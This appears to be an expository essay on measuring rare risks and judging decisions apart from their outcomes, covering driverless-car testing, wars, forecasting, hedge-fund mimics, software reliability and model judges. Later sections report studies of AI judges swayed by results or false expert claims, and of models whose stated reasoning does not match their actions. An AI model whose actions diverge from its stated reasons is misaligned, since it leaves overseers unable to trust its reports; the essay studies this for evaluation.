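Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, does similar calculations for self-driving cars. In the official figures it uses, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting injuries | Miles, counting crashes |
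|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures happen | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and more than 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

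As with grants, the number of events matters more than the number of trials. Over 11 billion miles, self-driving cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would have about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 for human drivers. An evaluator needs roughly that many deaths to detect the difference, however long they take to happen.

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 11 billion miles in less than a day and a half. Self-driving cars would therefore provide the evidence quickly if they replaced a large share of ordinary traffic. But the public would then be taking the risk that the test was supposed to rule out beforehand.

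*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody starts from ignorance, because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. It proposes asking how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it, and the car drives 100 million miles without a death. Engineers who began 90% sure that it was the safer kind should end up 98.6% sure, and those who began 50% sure should end up 89% sure. This is a more realistic way to reason, but after the same miles the second group has eight times as much doubt left. The post concedes that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

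### The long peace

Researchers who study war cannot add trials the way engineers can by building more cars. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether the risk has fallen or the world has been lucky. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether a model with a constant risk could account for the pattern. The data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

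Clauset found that the constant-risk model could easily produce both the two world wars and the peace that followed. That peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. He says in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with more information, such as who fought and where, might shorten the wait somewhat.

A rough check gives an even longer wait. Two world wars in 181 years is about one every 90 years. By the rule of three, the lack of a third would become surprising about 270 years after the second, around the year 2215. Clauset's estimate is shorter because his model uses the sizes and dates of all the wars, not just the two largest.

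The data can't support the claim, in the summary published with Clauset's paper, that the likelihood of a large war "has not changed over 200 years". If world wars occur once every 90 years on average, the chance of having none from 1945 to 2026 is about 41%. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance would be 64%. The peace so far is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the halved risk as under the constant one. In the abstract, Clauset makes the better claim that the historical pattern limits how large any change in the risk could have been.

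### Forecasting a one-in-a-thousand event

Forecasters who give probabilities for rare events face the same shortage. Take an event with a true probability of 0.1%, which one forecaster puts at 0.1% and another at 1%. When the event doesn't happen, the odds that the first forecaster is the accurate one rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or less than 1%. When it does happen, they fall by a factor of ten. Because these factors multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. The average gain per question is

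0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.00674.

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.00, so it takes 3.00 ÷ 0.00674, or about 445, independent questions on average.

A single record of 445 questions may be far from that average. There is a 64% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the evidence favours the accurate forecaster by 56 to 1. If one happens, the ratio drops to less than 6 to 1. There is a 7% chance that two or more happen, in which case the evidence favours the other forecaster.

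The number of questions needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. Telling a correct forecast of 1 in 100,000 from a forecast of 1 in 10,000 takes about 45,000 questions. The number also grows when the forecasts are closer together, and telling a correct forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 9,700 questions.

Nobody can collect 445 independent questions about nuclear war. A yearly question gives one result a year. A weekly question gives 52, but each week has only about a fifty-second of the yearly risk, so the evaluator needs about 52 times as many questions and waits just as long. Asking about 445 banks in the same year wouldn't give 445 independent results, because one financial crisis could decide many of the answers.

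An evaluator could instead test a forecaster on 445 unrelated rare events, such as coups, dam failures and surprise bankruptcies. The results would be useful evidence of whether the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1% in general. But forecasters can look up how often coups and bankruptcies have happened, and a first-ever event has no such history. Someone who relies on the forecaster's probability of a nuclear war must assume that the skill carries over, which the 445 results can't show.

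### A perfect decade that hides ruin

A trader's record without disasters can be misleading, because the same strategy can produce both steady gains and eventual ruin. Suppose that each year a fund has a 98% chance of beating cash by 2% and a 2% chance of losing everything. Its expected gain is slightly below zero (0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04), yet it has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of beating cash ten years in a row.

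| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of 10 flawless years | Chance of 30 flawless years | Flawless years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 298 |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 148 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 58 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 28 |

The usual statistics make such a fund look excellent. If its annual gains have a standard deviation of one percentage point, its measured Sharpe ratio is 2, and after ten years its t-statistic is above 6. The true standard deviation, including the possibility of ruin, is about 14 percentage points, but an analyst could not infer that from the ten years of returns.

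Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that a manager with no skill can produce such a record on purpose. Suppose a manager has $100 million and wants to report $110 million. She sells 110 million contracts that each pay the buyer $1 if a share index ends below a chosen level. At a fair price of about 9 cents each, the sale brings in $10 million. The index has roughly a 91% chance of staying above the level, in which case the fund keeps its $110 million. Otherwise the fund owes all of it to the buyers. The fund's expected value is still $100 million, so the manager has added nothing.

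Repeating this every year produces ten years of 10% excess returns with a probability of at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. A manager who could reliably earn those returns through skill would have an identical record. Ten perfect years therefore multiply the odds that a manager is skilled, rather than a mimic of this kind, by at most 2.6. If only one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are mimics, the perfect record raises the probability of skill from 10% to 22%.

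The mimic is paid well in the meantime. Foster and Young calculate that under the common fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the excess returns, the skilled manager of a $100 million fund would earn over $80 million in ten years, while the mimic's expected earnings would be over $40 million.

Foster and Young then test the usual reforms. Paying bonuses only when a fund reaches a new high doesn't stop the mimic, whose fund reaches one every year until it collapses. Making the manager invest in the fund doesn't help much either, because the mimic's own stake keeps its expected value and the mimic still collects fees. For a bonus postponed in full for ten years, Foster and Young give an expected payment of $43.3 million, but that appears to be the bonus if the fund survives. Allowing for the 61.4% chance of collapse reduces it to about $17 million, still a large sum for a manager who adds no value.

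Penalties that deter mimics also drive out skilled managers. Suppose managers must deposit $10 million and lose it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could instead invest that money privately and, at 10% a year above cash, earn an extra $15.9 million in ten years, so the fee must exceed $15.9 million to attract that manager. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of collecting the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, and breaks even at the same fee. Changing the deposit changes both thresholds equally.

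This result assumes that the mimic cares only about expected earnings, and most people would hesitate at a 61% chance of ruin. Foster and Young answer that a mimic can spread the risk by running several funds under separate names. They also point out that this can happen without fraud, because a manager who sincerely believes in a strategy with a hidden risk of collapse will have the same record and collect the same fees. The 2010 paper *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone, and that reforms must come with openness about managers' positions and strategies.

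### Being right about whether, and about how much

Even a forecaster who gets the probability of a disaster right may be badly wrong about the size of the loss. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs*, Nassim Taleb (2020) distinguishes binary forecasts, which concern whether an event happens, from a person's gain or loss, which usually depends on how large the event is. If someone sells insurance for 1 a month and correctly expects no claim in 95% of months, but the average claim is 30, the seller still loses an average of 0.5 a month (1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5).

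The distinction matters most when losses have a heavy tail. Under the Pareto distribution used earlier for grants, the average loss above a threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, where a is the tail index. Two forecasters may agree that there is a 1% chance each year of a loss above $1 million but disagree about the index. One who believes it is 1.5 expects such losses to average $3 million, while one who believes it is 1.2 expects $6 million. Both give the same forecast of whether a loss will exceed $1 million, so scoring that forecast cannot show whose index is more accurate. To find out, an evaluator would need the sizes of roughly 160 losses above $1 million, which would take about 16,000 years to collect.

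Forecasting tournaments can partly meet this objection by asking about several thresholds, such as losses above $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Forecasters then have to state how bad they think an event could be. But fewer losses cross each higher threshold, so there are too few results to check the forecasts about the largest losses. Taleb's distinction also matters less when the outcome is all or nothing, as when any loss above a certain size would bankrupt the company.

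### Counting near misses

Safety engineers often count a milder, more frequent event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and air bags will still protect people in driverless cars, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. A hundred cars could then finish the test in about a year.

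Counting crashes instead of deaths is a sensible way to find problems early, but it assumes that the ratio of deaths to crashes stays the same. In the RAND figures, human drivers have about one death per 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as deadly, deaths would rise by 50% while the crash statistics improved. Checking the ratio would require counting deaths, which the method was meant to avoid.

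The counts can also be hard to compare. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that seven were too minor for an official report, which leaves four. At the rates they use, human drivers would have had about 2.5 reported crashes over that distance, or about 5 including an estimate of unreported ones. Whether Google's cars did better or worse than human drivers depends on which of the 11 crashes should count.

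### Splitting the disaster into steps

A disaster that requires several failures looks much easier to study. If it needs three separate failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all three is 1 in a million. An evaluator can check each failure's probability with about 300 failure-free trials, or about 900 in total, instead of the 3 million needed to check the combined probability directly.

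The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for a popular design in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence implies that two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a joint failure is about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that chance could be as high as about 1%.

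Real programs tend to fail together. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two given versions fail together on 1 input in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

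Testing can show that versions of a program don't fail independently, but it can't confirm that they do at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers can defend the assumption of independence for hardware by giving each component its own casing and power supply, but Butler and Finelli argue that programmers' mistakes have no such physical separation.

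### Testing the bad cases more often

A tester can create dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them. Suppose that failures happen only on icy night trips, which make up 1 in 1,000 of all trips. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those icy trips end in failure, then fewer than one in a million of all trips do. Showing this takes 3,000 icy trips without a failure, instead of 3 million ordinary ones. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and accelerated testing for this sort of reason.

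The saving depends on failures happening only on ice. If the tester also makes 3,000 clean trips in ordinary conditions, those trips rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and ordinary conditions account for nearly all driving. The tester also has to know how common icy nights are, and a simulated car must skid like a real one. Engineers often have good reason to trust such assumptions for mechanical parts, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of.

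Faster testing helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. But flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs to remove.

### Extrapolating from the tail

The remaining approach is to measure fairly rare events and extend the pattern to much rarer ones. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who collected data on wars, found that their frequency falls as an inverse power of the number of deaths. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that this treats catastrophic wars and small ones as results of the same process, so common small wars provide evidence about rare large ones.

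A small error in the power causes a large error when we extrapolate far beyond the data. If the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls in inverse proportion to the size raised to the power 0.5, a war that has passed 10,000 deaths has a 1 in 32 chance of passing 10 million. If the power is 0.7, the chance is 1 in 126. The calculation also assumes that the same pattern holds between the two sizes. A nuclear war might follow a different pattern, which we can't learn from small wars.

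Software engineers have also tried extrapolating how a program's failure rate falls as developers remove faults. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one program whose failure rate had fallen to 0.0008 per input by the sixth fault. Even if the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years of testing.

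Jones and colleagues (2025) found a more useful version for AI systems in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. An ordinary test records only whether each query produces a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each query would produce one, so even a query that yielded only safe answers contributed information. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as the number of queries increased.

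Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The developer can therefore expect dangerous answers after release even though the test produced none.

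Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries and found that they could predict dangerous behaviour across increases of up to a thousandfold. This is much better evidence than an untested extrapolation, but a forecast for a millionfold increase would still assume that the pattern continues beyond the range they could sample. It would also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test. People trying to misuse a model will search for its weak points, and no sample collected before release can show what they will find.

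### The system changes before the trials arrive

Running enough trials to replace all these assumptions would take so long that the thing being measured would usually change in the meantime. In the RAND report, the death rate for human drivers fell 37% in 19 years, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. That change is larger than the 20% difference the 500-year test was meant to detect.

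The system under test usually changes even faster, partly because testing reveals faults that its developers then fix. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, so confidence in the new version has to come from a new run without failures. Fixes also bring smaller and smaller gains. In one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times the expected time after 130. The ratio rose because the developers had already removed the faults that showed up most often.

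A clean record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's failures from another's. A good record also tends to attract new users and tasks, which change the conditions the system runs under.

A popular language model may answer a billion queries before its developer replaces it. If none of those answers were failures, the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above three in a billion. But someone would have to recognise every failure, including those that look like good answers. Many of the queries would also be near copies of one another, so they would amount to fewer independent trials, and the limit wouldn't apply to the model's successor.

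Regulators have mostly stopped asking for proof from trials alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's operators could not assume that its safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. They had to rely on separate safety systems for any reliability beyond that.

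## Can the decision be judged without its result?

When a record can't become long enough to prove anything, an evaluator can try to grade the decisions themselves. This requires a standard other than the outcome and judges who can apply it fairly, which is hard to do if they know how the decisions turned out.

### The same operation, rated after success and after failure

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead with the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive, the operation gives the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it,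 so the decision looks good. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student saw both versions, separated by other cases. Across the seven pairs, students rated the version with the good outcome 0.70 points higher on average. This difference probably understates the bias, because many students remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

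The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment, using gambles, and told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the score even when he didn't take it. When he chose the certain $200, his decision scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

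Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The experiment used a single story, so the effect may differ in size for other decisions. Every participant saw an outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

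Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). Telling judges to ignore the result is therefore a weak safeguard, and hiding it from them is safer.

### Language models as judges

A direct test of this bias in language models would have them rate the same decision after a good outcome and after a bad one. Several recent experiments come close to this. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied agents that write themselves lessons after each run. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, and a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run and assigned it a success or a failure, and a model wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the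 same model then read the lesson, the log and the previous result, and chose a tool for the next run.

One more failure should hardly matter here, because it lowers the success rate of a tool that has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs from 85.0% to only 84.6%. But when the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson drawn from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that knew about the same failure but read an irrelevant note chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time.

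Some of those choices are defensible, since a recent failure can be a sign of a fault that is still there. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of bad luck appeared in six of the 11 models, and any effect in the other five was below 10 points. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

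Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand. This reminder lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%, which is less than one would hope, as is also the case with people. The second remedy gave the model the same instruction after successes as after failures and allowed it to say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%.

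*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model judge learns the result. In 1,255 runs, agents wrote software tests for bugs that nobody had fixed yet. A visible check showed whether each test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. A hidden check then showed whether the test was useful, meaning that it passed once the real fix was in place, passed again when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code.

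A model judge rated the quality of the agent's work without seeing either check. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.728, so a randomly chosen useful run had about a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen useless one. When Yan and colleagues told the judge the result of the visible check, its AUC rose by 0.103. The judge's rating now partly repeats a result the evaluator already had, which makes the judge appear to have improved. The visible check carries real information about the work, so this isn't outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense, but it does show that a rating meant to measure process can depend heavily on the result.

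Judges can also defer to other people's verdicts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly and scored the work 0.99. When the judge read a false verdict from a supposed expert beforehand, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70. Model judges may also ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final answer is right, a related weakness that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight". An evaluator can check for this by planting faults that leave the final reply unchanged, the kind that *trajectory-judge* (2026) addresses.

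Deleting the result from the file doesn't hide it from a model whose training data contained it. Trading tests on past markets have the same problem, and *HindsightBench* (2026) offers a way to check a given model for it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that signs that a model recalls companies' results drop sharply for dates after its training data end, so a model is a safer reviewer of decisions made after that point.

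### Comparing choices with a solver's

The strictest way to judge a decision is to compare it with a computed best choice. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 from before the shared cards appear and 10,000 from after. The answers come from solvers, programs that calculate a strategy no opponent can exploit. Unlike AIVAT, which corrects the result of a hand for luck, this test grades the choice without using the result.

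Zhuang and colleagues balanced the test so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising are each correct about a quarter of the time. Without this balance, a player who always folded would score close to 90%. The original GPT-4 chose the solver's action 66% of the time, and a small Llama model that Zhuang and colleagues trained on solved situations chose it 81% of the time.

Judging poker players by their choices takes far fewer trials than judging them by their winnings. Zhuang and colleagues had two versions of the Llama model, with accuracies of 80.6% and 69.6%, play each other for 50,000 hands. The more accurate one won 24.8 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). With a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, an evaluator would need about 21,600 hands for an 80% chance of detecting that edge from winnings. Detecting the difference in accuracy takes only about 240 solved situations for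 each model.

A single session can supply that many. If a player makes two decisions per hand over 500 hands, and half of those decisions have a clear best answer, the session yields 500 gradable decisions. The player's win rate over the same hands has a standard error of 58 bb/100, which makes it almost useless.

But accuracy is a crude measure because it counts every mistake equally. A player whose 20 errors cost 0.1 big blinds each gets the same grade as one whose 20 errors cost 5 each, although the first lost 2 big blinds and the second 100 in expected value. A better measure adds up the expected value lost on each choice.

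Scoring by accuracy also gives lower marks to players who randomize correctly. PokerBench includes a situation if the solver chooses one action more than half the time. Suppose the solver bets with a certain hand 60% of the time and checks 40% of the time, because the two actions are worth the same against an opponent who plays equally well. A perfect player who copies this mixture will score only 60% on such hands, while a player who always bets will score 100%. Zhuang and colleagues argue that any nearly optimal strategy must agree with their answers, but this is true only where the solver almost always makes the same choice.

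The solver's answer also assumes a strong opponent. Folding may be right against someone who bluffs at the proper rate and wrong against someone who bluffs constantly. Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A player who splits evenly between rock and scissors is closer to the ideal strategy than a player who always plays rock, but the first player can never beat the second.

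Zhuang and colleagues use this to help explain why GPT-4 beat their more accurate Llama model by 22.2 bb/100. That match lasted only 1,000 hands, so its standard error was about 41 bb/100, and if the two players were equally good, GPT-4 would still win by at least that much nearly 30% of the time. They point to GPT-4's unorthodox bets and Llama's passive play. These may be real weaknesses in Llama's game, but the match is weak evidence that GPT-4 is the better player.

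Solvers exist only for closed problems, where somebody knows all the possible actions, the rules and the payoffs. For other problems, an answer key is often impractical to make, according to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026). The researchers could not produce a credible one for their own experiment.

### Comparing choices with the alternatives

An evaluator who can't work out the best choice may still be able to check whether the actual choice did better than a random pick from the same options, as rta-bench-1 did with shares. This method still uses results, but it removes the luck common to all the options.

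Suppose a cinema manager chooses one of 21 new films each week, and national figures later show how all 21 did. Weather and holidays move every film's takings together, with a standard deviation of 3 (in thousands). Each film's own luck has a standard deviation of 4, so the total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The manager's picks earn 1 more than the average film.

| What the evaluator compares the pick with | Weeks needed |
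|---|---|
| A fixed target | 196 |
| One random alternative | 251 |
| The average of all 20 alternatives | 132 |

Comparing the chosen film with one random film is worse than comparing it with a fixed target, because the random film's luck adds noise. Averaging over all the alternatives removes most of this extra noise, but the chosen film's own luck still affects all three comparisons.

The method assumes that the evaluator can see how the rejected options turned out and that choosing one wouldn't have changed its result. These assumptions are reasonable for a small purchase of a large company's shares, but not for a grant that would have created the project. In a simulation, an evaluator can return to the moment of the decision and run each option many times to estimate its expected value, though only within the simulated world.

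The list of alternatives should also contain the options that a competent person would have considered at the time. Almost anyone who knows the rules of chess will beat an opponent who plays random legal moves, so doing so is little evidence of skill. The evaluator should calculate the comparison rather than judge it by intuition, because Baron and Hershey's studies of gambles show that people rate a decision lower when they learn that the rejected option would have paid more.

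### Blind review by experts

For most important decisions, no solver can compute the best choice and no one can see how the alternatives would have turned out. The remaining way to judge them is for experts to review what the decision-maker knew, which options they considered and why they chose as they did. The decision-maker should write this down before the result is known, because their memory of it will change afterwards.

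Removing the result from a case file does not hide it if the choice of cases reveals it. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If an organisation sends only its failures for review, reviewers know the result before opening the file. The sample has to include successes, preferably chosen at random.

Experts who review the same file often disagree. The Norwegian grant reviews discussed earlier had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29 per review. Ratings this noisy can't predict much, and noise in the results weakens the prediction further. In the first section's example, half the bets were good and half bad, and each won or lost 100. Decision quality explains only 4% of the variance in those results, so even perfect knowledge of it would correlate at only 0.2 with a single result. If a review has a reliability of 0.25 and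 measures nothing but decision quality and random error, its correlation with the result is 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1. One would therefore expect a correlation of 0.1 from honest reviewers with a fair amount of insight, but much worse reviewers might reach the same figure in a field with less luck.

The hidden check in Yan and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence, at least for model reviewers. They measured how much a blind rating improves an evaluator's prediction of usefulness when the evaluator already knows the visible result and how much time and computing the run used. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, raised the AUC by 0.050 (95% range 0.020 to 0.081). Four smaller judges raised it by 0.014 to 0.023, and none of those gains was distinguishable from zero.

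Eight simple measures of behaviour, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its tests, provided much of what the large judge contributed. Accounting for them reduced the gain from the judge from 0.050 to 0.020, and on the stricter of two calculations the remaining gain could be zero. Yan and colleagues attribute the large judge's success to its size, which is plausible, but they tested only one judge that large, and all five judges belong to the same family of models.

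They also hid the raw output of the agent's tools from the judge, leaving only the agent's own account of its work. This made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the ratings. One worrying explanation is that the judge had relied mostly on the agent's account even when it could see the raw output.

### When the reasons don't match the choice

A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the explanation may not have produced the choice. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined the play and reasoning of language models. Besides factual mistakes and crude rules of thumb, they found a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's action departs from its stated reasoning. For example, a model might explain why it should fold, but then call.

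Lin and colleagues then trained a model to imitate good play and rewarded it for individual steps. Its style of reasoning improved, but it still couldn't play accurately. Anyone who graded only its explanations would probably have overestimated its progress.

Reviewers should therefore grade both the choice and the reasons for it. With an AI agent, they can also test whether the reasons are real by changing a fact and running the agent again. If the agent's stated reason for choosing a supplier was its low price, doubling that price should change the choice. A person would remember making the decision the first time, so reviewers can't run the same test on people, but they can check whether a person's stated reasons fit their other decisions.

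### The case for results

A strong argument against judging decisions without their results is that expert reviewers can agree and still be wrong. For centuries, physicians reviewing a colleague's decision to bleed a feverish patient would have approved of it without knowing the result. Adding more reviewers would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain. The number of patients who died was what eventually counted against bleeding.

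Automated reviewers can also share a mistake. One grader in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) marked answers to chemistry questions as meeting the requirements 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.5% in the human labels. Ten copies of that grader would agree with one another but be just as lenient.

Process grades also depend on results. A reviewer can approve the bypass operation only because somebody counted how many earlier patients died. Without such counts, reviewers could judge the decision only against what experts believed at the time. Anyone whose career depends on reviewers will also learn to write explanations that reviewers like, which can improve the grade but can't change the number of deaths.

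Reviewers can always excuse a single failure as bad luck, and they will often be right. A long series of failures is harder to excuse. If reviewers estimate that each of someone's bets has a 60% chance of winning, but the person wins only 40 of 100 independent bets, it is sensible to conclude that the estimate is wrong, because if it were right, a record that bad would have a chance of only about 4 in 100,000.

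This argument shows that reviewers need results to check their standards, but not that one result, or even ten, is enough to grade one person well. It also doesn't help when the results that matter almost never arrive.

### Putting grades and results together

Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of evidence. In the earlier example, a person either always takes the good side of the bet and wins 60% of the time, or always takes the bad side and wins 40%. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start. A reviewer who doesn't know the results reads the person's notes. If such reviewers approve 80% of good decision-makers and 30% of bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds that this person is good by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. As before, each win multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each loss divides them by 1.5.

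| Evidence | Odds that the person decides well | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Approval | 2.67 to 1 | 73% |
| Approval, then 6 wins in 10 bets | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Approval, then 4 wins in 10 bets | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| Approval, then 45 wins in 100 bets | 0.046 to 1 | 4% |

The reviewer's opinion still carries some weight after four wins in ten bets, but 45 wins in 100 far outweigh it. On average, the reviewer's approval provides about as much evidence as 12 bets by a good decision-maker. If good decision-makers won 51% of the time and bad ones 49%, it would provide as much as about 1,200 bets. A moderately good reviewer is therefore more useful when results are noisier.

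The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer doesn't know the result. If a reviewer simply approves every bet that wins, the approval adds no evidence beyond the win itself. An evaluator who counts both will multiply even odds by 1.5 twice and reach 69%, when the correct answer is 60%. Reviewers should therefore submit their grades before anyone sees the results.

Several reviewers add less than they seem to if they might share a mistake. Five independent approvals would raise the probability to 99%. If there is a 10% chance that all five reviewers follow a mistaken rule that approves everyone, the same approvals raise it only to 79%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the reviewers follow that rule, which a sixth reviewer from the same school can't settle.

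Results can show whether reviewers can tell good decisions from bad ones, even if no single person has a long record. If the reviewers are as good as assumed here, the people they approve will win about 54.5% of their bets and the people they reject about 44.4%. An evaluator needs roughly 380 independent bets from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and every bet can come from a different person. An organisation with hundreds of decision-makers can therefore test its reviewers in one round of results, provided it lets the rejected people bet too.
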